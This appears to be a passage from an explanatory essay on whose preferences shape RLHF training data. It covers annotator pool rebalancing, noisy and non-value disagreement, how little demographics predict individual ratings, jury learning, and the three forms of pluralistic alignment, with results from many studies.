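They tested the models on 3,000 questions generated from 75 principles for AI behaviour, which about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers by how well they fitted the principles. With the largest Llama model, the panel version beat the version trained on everyone 61.8% of the time, and the weighted version beat it 52.0%. The order was the same at all three model sizes.

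Rebalancing did change behaviour, but the panel version's 62% win rate probably owes little to representativeness. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighted objective equals the average of the panel objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. Both methods therefore aim at the same demographic mix, so something else must account for most of the gap between the panel version's 62% and the weighted version's 52%. They drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one. They also gave every version the same number of training steps, so the panel version went through its small dataset about 20 times, while the version trained on everyone went through the full dataset twice. When they shortened the panel version's training to compensate, its lead shrank only slightly. They did not train on 145 randomly chosen annotators, which would have shown the effect of a small panel without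 quotas.

Another doubt is that only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in the United States. The version trained on the panel's feedback still beat the one trained on PRISM's own US sample 57.6% of the time in a test of American principles. Matching the census on seven traits evidently doesn't ensure that the people chosen think like Americans.

The weighted version's 52.0% is a better guide to the effect of rebalancing because it uses all the data, but it reflects two changes. The weighting counts each annotator equally before adjusting for demographics, whereas the unweighted version gives more influence to people who made more comparisons. Some of the two-point gain could come from reducing the influence of prolific annotators, which would need no demographic information.

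### Disagreement that is not about values

The pool example assumes that when annotators choose differently, they want different things. Zhang and colleagues challenge this in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), tracing most disagreement in preference data to underspecified tasks and response style. If a user asks for a poem about autumn without giving a length, one annotator may pick the short poem and another the long one. Clearer prompts, rather than more even recruiting, would resolve that disagreement.

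The prompts behind early RLHF suggest that such ordinary choices dominate. Ouyang and colleagues found that 1.1% of prompts in the reward model's training data asked for a moral judgment, 7.7% asked for opinions and 6.9% contained sensitive content. Pei's argument applies most clearly to that small part of the data, but it also extends to style. Whether an answer seems curt or warm is the kind of judgment on which POPQUORN's annotators differed by age and education. That disagreement doesn't explain why people like different styles.

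Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many responses in preference data express no preference, because people asked for a judgment will give one even when they have no view. One PRISM annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same person scored two nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 about 20% of the time.

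Ghafouri and colleagues found that the noise from such responses skews in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators scored how harmful various prompts were, the less consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Skewed noise can do more damage than random choices, which pull every group towards 0.5 and so narrow the reward gap without changing its sign. If the noise were random in the example above, A would still win in the representative pool.

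This shows how fragile a majority label can be, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Someone who scores every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, so filtering for consistency may also favour strict annotators, and choosing a filter then becomes another way of deciding whose views count. Demographic and ideological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, which slightly supports Pei's argument. If no group answers more inconsistently than another, inconsistency is unlikely to cause the gaps between groups. It does make those gaps harder to measure, and balancing the pool demographically would not reduce it.

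### Guidelines and AI-generated feedback

Annotators also choose within limits that a company sets. Ouyang and colleagues told their annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same people would rank some answers in the opposite order under the two instructions. In these cases, the labels largely reflect the values of whoever wrote the guidelines. Anthropic's early approach, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, left much more to the annotators, whose common sense defined what counted as helpful or harmless. Pei's argument applies more strongly when annotators have that much discretion.

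Companies have since handed much of the work to AI. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges or revises answers according to written principles, and developers train on the output. Chalkidis found that Meta and Alibaba described most of their training data as model-generated, and that the 2025 documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 did not explain how the companies used human feedback in training. Rebalancing the annotators would change a model trained this way only through any remaining human comparisons or the earlier human labels that shaped the AI judge. The people who write the principles influence the model more directly, and the pool statistics above do not describe them.

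## Demographic groups, individual annotators and pluralistic alignment

Pei recommends balancing annotators by demographics. How much this achieves depends on how closely people's judgments follow their demographics. Group averages can differ even when knowing a person's group barely helps to predict that person's ratings.

Take two equally large groups whose average ratings of a comment differ by 0.29 points, the gap between Black and White annotators' offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN. Suppose that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1 point. Group membership then explains this share of the variation:

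(0.29 / 2)² / (1² + (0.29 / 2)²) ≈ 2%

Predicting each person's rating from their group's average instead of the overall average would reduce the typical error by about 1%. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the stricter group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other group only 58% of the time. But with 100 people from each group, the stricter group's average is higher about 98% of the time.

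Real datasets closely resemble this example. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement about the same text each demographic trait explains. No single trait explained more than 2.6% of it in POPQUORN, or more than 6.2% in any of the three datasets they studied.

### Predicting individuals

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a person shares their group's average view. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give the example that White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but this does not mean that every White annotator is.

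They tested whether demographics help predict individual labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their starting model combined a shared language model with a separate output layer for each annotator, which learned how that person labels. They then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators into random groups of the same sizes. Predictions of women's labels scored 62.23 out of 100 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with random ones. No difference was statistically significant for any group.

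The model had already learned from each annotator's own labels, about 22 per person in the full sample, so this result shows only that demographics add nothing once you know how someone labels. They might still help the model predict the labels of annotators whose labels it has not seen. The four traits also did not include race.

*Beyond Demographics*, which Pei co-wrote two years later, fills both gaps. Orlikowski and colleagues combined five datasets, with 147,648 labels from 2,614 annotators in the United States. Two are POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. The other three cover how intimate a tweet seems, how positive or negative a tweet is, and how safe a chatbot conversation is. All five record the annotators' age, gender, race and education.

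The team trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open language model, to predict the rating that a particular annotator gave a particular text. They trained four versions:

- on the text alone;
- on the text and the annotator's demographics;
- on the text and an ID, an arbitrary number that stands for the annotator;
- on the text, the demographics and the ID.

The model had the same kind of output layer as a reward model. The team trained each version 30 times so that small differences could be distinguished from chance.

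When the annotators were in the training data and only the texts were new, demographics improved the predictions a little and annotator IDs improved them much more. Adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. If the model had learned how, say, older women tend to rate emails, its predictions should also have improved for older women who weren't in the training data.

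To explain the earlier gain, the team compared two sets of familiar annotators. Demographics helped with annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique, but gave no consistent gain for those with common combinations. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her description works as an ID.

Orlikowski and colleagues think the reason may be that demographics have only small effects on labels, not that language models can't learn these effects. Even the versions with IDs predicted only moderately well.

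These findings revise part of Pei's position. In 2023 he hoped for systems that match everyone's "beliefs and backgrounds", but a person's background is a poor predictor of how they will rate a text, and one recruit from a group can't represent the rest of it.

The case for a varied annotator pool still holds, because it doesn't depend on predicting individuals' labels. Pollsters balance their samples by age and sex without knowing how any particular 60-year-old will vote. Recruiting more varied people also provides their actual labels, which were the useful information in *Beyond Demographics*.

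Small demographic effects limit what balancing the annotator pool can achieve. If a group makes up 13% of the population and rates comments 0.29 points higher than everyone else, leaving it out entirely lowers the average rating by only 0.04 points. Balance should matter more for texts that groups rate very differently. Orlikowski and colleagues note that demographic effects seem strongest when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when gay annotators rate homophobic comments.

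### When demographics help, and whom they hurt

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, got a contrary result using toxicity ratings from the same source as *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They trained a model to predict individual ratings from 0 to 4 and varied the information it received about the annotator. The survey answers in the table cover annotators' online habits, their experience of toxic content and whether they think it is a problem.

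| Information added to the text | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Here demographics helped but IDs did not. The original data had no IDs, however, so Fleisig and colleagues gave a number to each distinct set of answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers identified almost everyone, as rare combinations of traits did in *Beyond Demographics*. The team appears to have held out comments rather than people for testing, so the best model may partly have been recognising individuals. The poor result for IDs fits this explanation if, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest, their model used written descriptions better than arbitrary numbers.

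Recognizing individual annotators probably doesn't explain everything. The team also tested a model given only each annotator's race, the social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Its error was 0.79, and on average 31 annotators shared each combination. Two of those facts are not demographic, though, and a model given only race did no better than one given no information about the annotator.

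Wang and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They asked language models to predict whether an annotator would call a text offensive, with and without a demographic profile. The profile raised accuracy for individual annotators only from 58.7% to 58.9%. It helped more when the models estimated what share of all annotators would find a text offensive, cutting the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.132. They attribute this to averaging over n people, which divides the variance of individual quirks by n but preserves any difference the group shares.

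Some of that gain may have nothing to do with groups. Without profiles, a model is likely to give the same yes or no for every annotator, so its average for a text tends towards 0 or 1. Profiles make the answers vary, and this can bring the average closer to that of a divided public even if the variation doesn't reflect the annotators' actual views. Wang and colleagues found that profiles made models less likely to predict that everyone agrees. Shuffling the profiles among annotators would show how much of the gain depends on matching each annotator with the right profile.

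Average results can also improve while results for particular groups get worse. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 open models on three of the five tasks from *Beyond Demographics*. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five ratings with the distribution of ratings from each group. Without a profile, most models trained to follow instructions were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. This pattern held after the team corrected for the uneven number of ratings per group, the problem that weakened the similar finding by Sun and colleagues.

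Giving these instruction-trained models a profile brought their ratings slightly closer to those of White annotators and men, but further from those of Black and Asian annotators and women. Agreement fell most on offensiveness. The next table shows why, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Group's real difference from the average offensiveness rating | Change in the model's rating when given the profile |
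|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as the average annotator did, yet the models predicted that women would be more offended. Black annotators' ratings did differ from the average, but by less than the models predicted.

Models without instruction training moved closer to every group when given a profile. This suggests that instruction training is a source of the stereotyping, but the comparison can't show whether the cause is preference data, written examples or something else in that stage. Another reason for caution is that four of the five models in Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim's *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) agreed best with POPQUORN's politeness ratings when the prompt contained no demographics.

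### Keeping individual judgments

Perspectivists, who want to preserve disagreement, can do so without relying on demographic profiles. The simplest way is to publish every annotator's labels, not only the merged ones, as Pei and Jurgens did with POPQUORN. Other researchers can then choose how to combine the labels.

A developer can also train a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) did this in *Dealing with Disagreements* by treating each annotator's labels as a separate task, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* built on that design. But in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger prediction errors for annotators who disagreed more with others, the same people whose views a majority vote already discards.

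*Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) has developers choose explicitly whose views count. A developer assigns jury seats to people with stated characteristics, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats with annotators from the dataset and predicts how each would judge a new text. It repeats this with many sampled juries and combines the results into a verdict. Because the jurors are real annotators, the system can learn from their past labels. According to Fleisig and colleagues, its average error was 0.81 points with demographics and 0.61 with annotator IDs added, which agrees with the ranking in *Beyond Demographics*.

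One objection is that some views do not deserve to be respected. Few people would want a moderation system to reflect the lower offensiveness ratings that annotators with racist beliefs gave anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' study.

A perspectivist can reply that keeping a label is different from acting on it. A majority vote also counts racist annotators' labels, and it hides how much they affected the outcome. With separate labels, a developer can give more jury seats to the people a post targets, who Fleisig and colleagues argue are usually well placed to judge the harm. Someone still has the power to choose the jury, but the choice is visible, so others can challenge it.

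### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

An offensiveness rating is a number, but a chatbot can respond to disagreement in more than one way. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three forms of pluralism for a model. Suppose a user asks, "Should schools ban smartphones?"

| Form | What the model should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Present the whole range of reasonable answers | It sets out the cases for a full ban, for a ban during lessons and for no ban. |
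| Steerable | Faithfully adopt a chosen perspective | Asked to answer as a teacher who favours a ban, it argues as such a teacher would. |
| Distributional | Match the spread of answers in a population | If 55% of people want a full ban, about 55 of 100 separate replies favour one. |

The first form is named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. Someone has to decide where that range ends, so the objection that some views should not be honoured applies here too.

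Rebalancing the annotator pool does not by itself produce any of the three, because a standard reward model still gives each answer a single score.

The three forms also require different knowledge about people. An Overton answer depends on which views exist, not on who holds them. Matching a population depends on how common each view is, so group averages can help. Steering a model towards a demographic group is harder because it requires knowing how members of that group judge, and here the profiles in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* made results worse.

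A model can match the population overall without treating the groups within it fairly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences matches the overall 50–50 split exactly but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

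### Pei's work on representation

Pei's more recent work measures whether people feel that a model's answer represents them. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, including Pei, recruited 1,208 Americans through Prolific and matched them to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions on politics and personal values. For each, they wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight language models' answers represented their perspective.

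The team used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions. A model covered a viewpoint if the group holding it rated the model's answer at least 4 on average. The model's score is the share of viewpoints it covered, averaged across questions, so a score of 1 means every group felt represented on every question. On gun control, for example, the team found six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two of them would score 0.33.

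The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest. Even if each group could pick whichever of the eight answers suited it best, the score would reach only 0.69. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old, so the scores don't describe current chatbots.

The design fits what Pei had learned from *Beyond Demographics*. It selected participants by demographics but grouped them by opinion, so a Black conservative and a White conservative who voted alike would count as holding the same viewpoint.

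The groups could be very small, though. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint held by 5% of them came from about three people. A low score also doesn't always mean that a model left a view out. When the team weighted viewpoints by popularity, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, the score for satisfying only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it. Some of the shortfall could therefore come from wording or emphasis.

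Running such a study for every new model would be expensive, so the team also tested whether a language model could predict the ratings. The best method gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the participant's written view and their ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions ranked the models much as people had, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This kind of individual evidence also worked best in *Beyond Demographics*.

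Pei also co-wrote *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* (2025), which studies how language models combine large numbers of opinions. In a public consultation, thousands of people may comment while officials read only a summary, so a view that the summary omits may never reach them. Like the Overton benchmark, the study evaluates representation, but the people it concerns have already stated their views, so nobody needs to infer those views from demographics.

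A third project proposes a way to achieve representation but does not measure it. *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, a 2026 position paper by Shah, South and colleagues, including Pei, argues that people should own a record of their preferences, written in ordinary language. Users could share parts of it with different AI services and withdraw access later. A service would then learn what someone wants from that person's own words instead of guessing from behaviour, as it usually does today.

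Personalization would avoid the ecological fallacy, but it is a different goal from representing a population, and it could work against Overton pluralism. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that language models cover a narrower range of views once a user's own belief is known. A chatbot that reads its user's preferences before answering might therefore leave out more of the views the user doesn't share.
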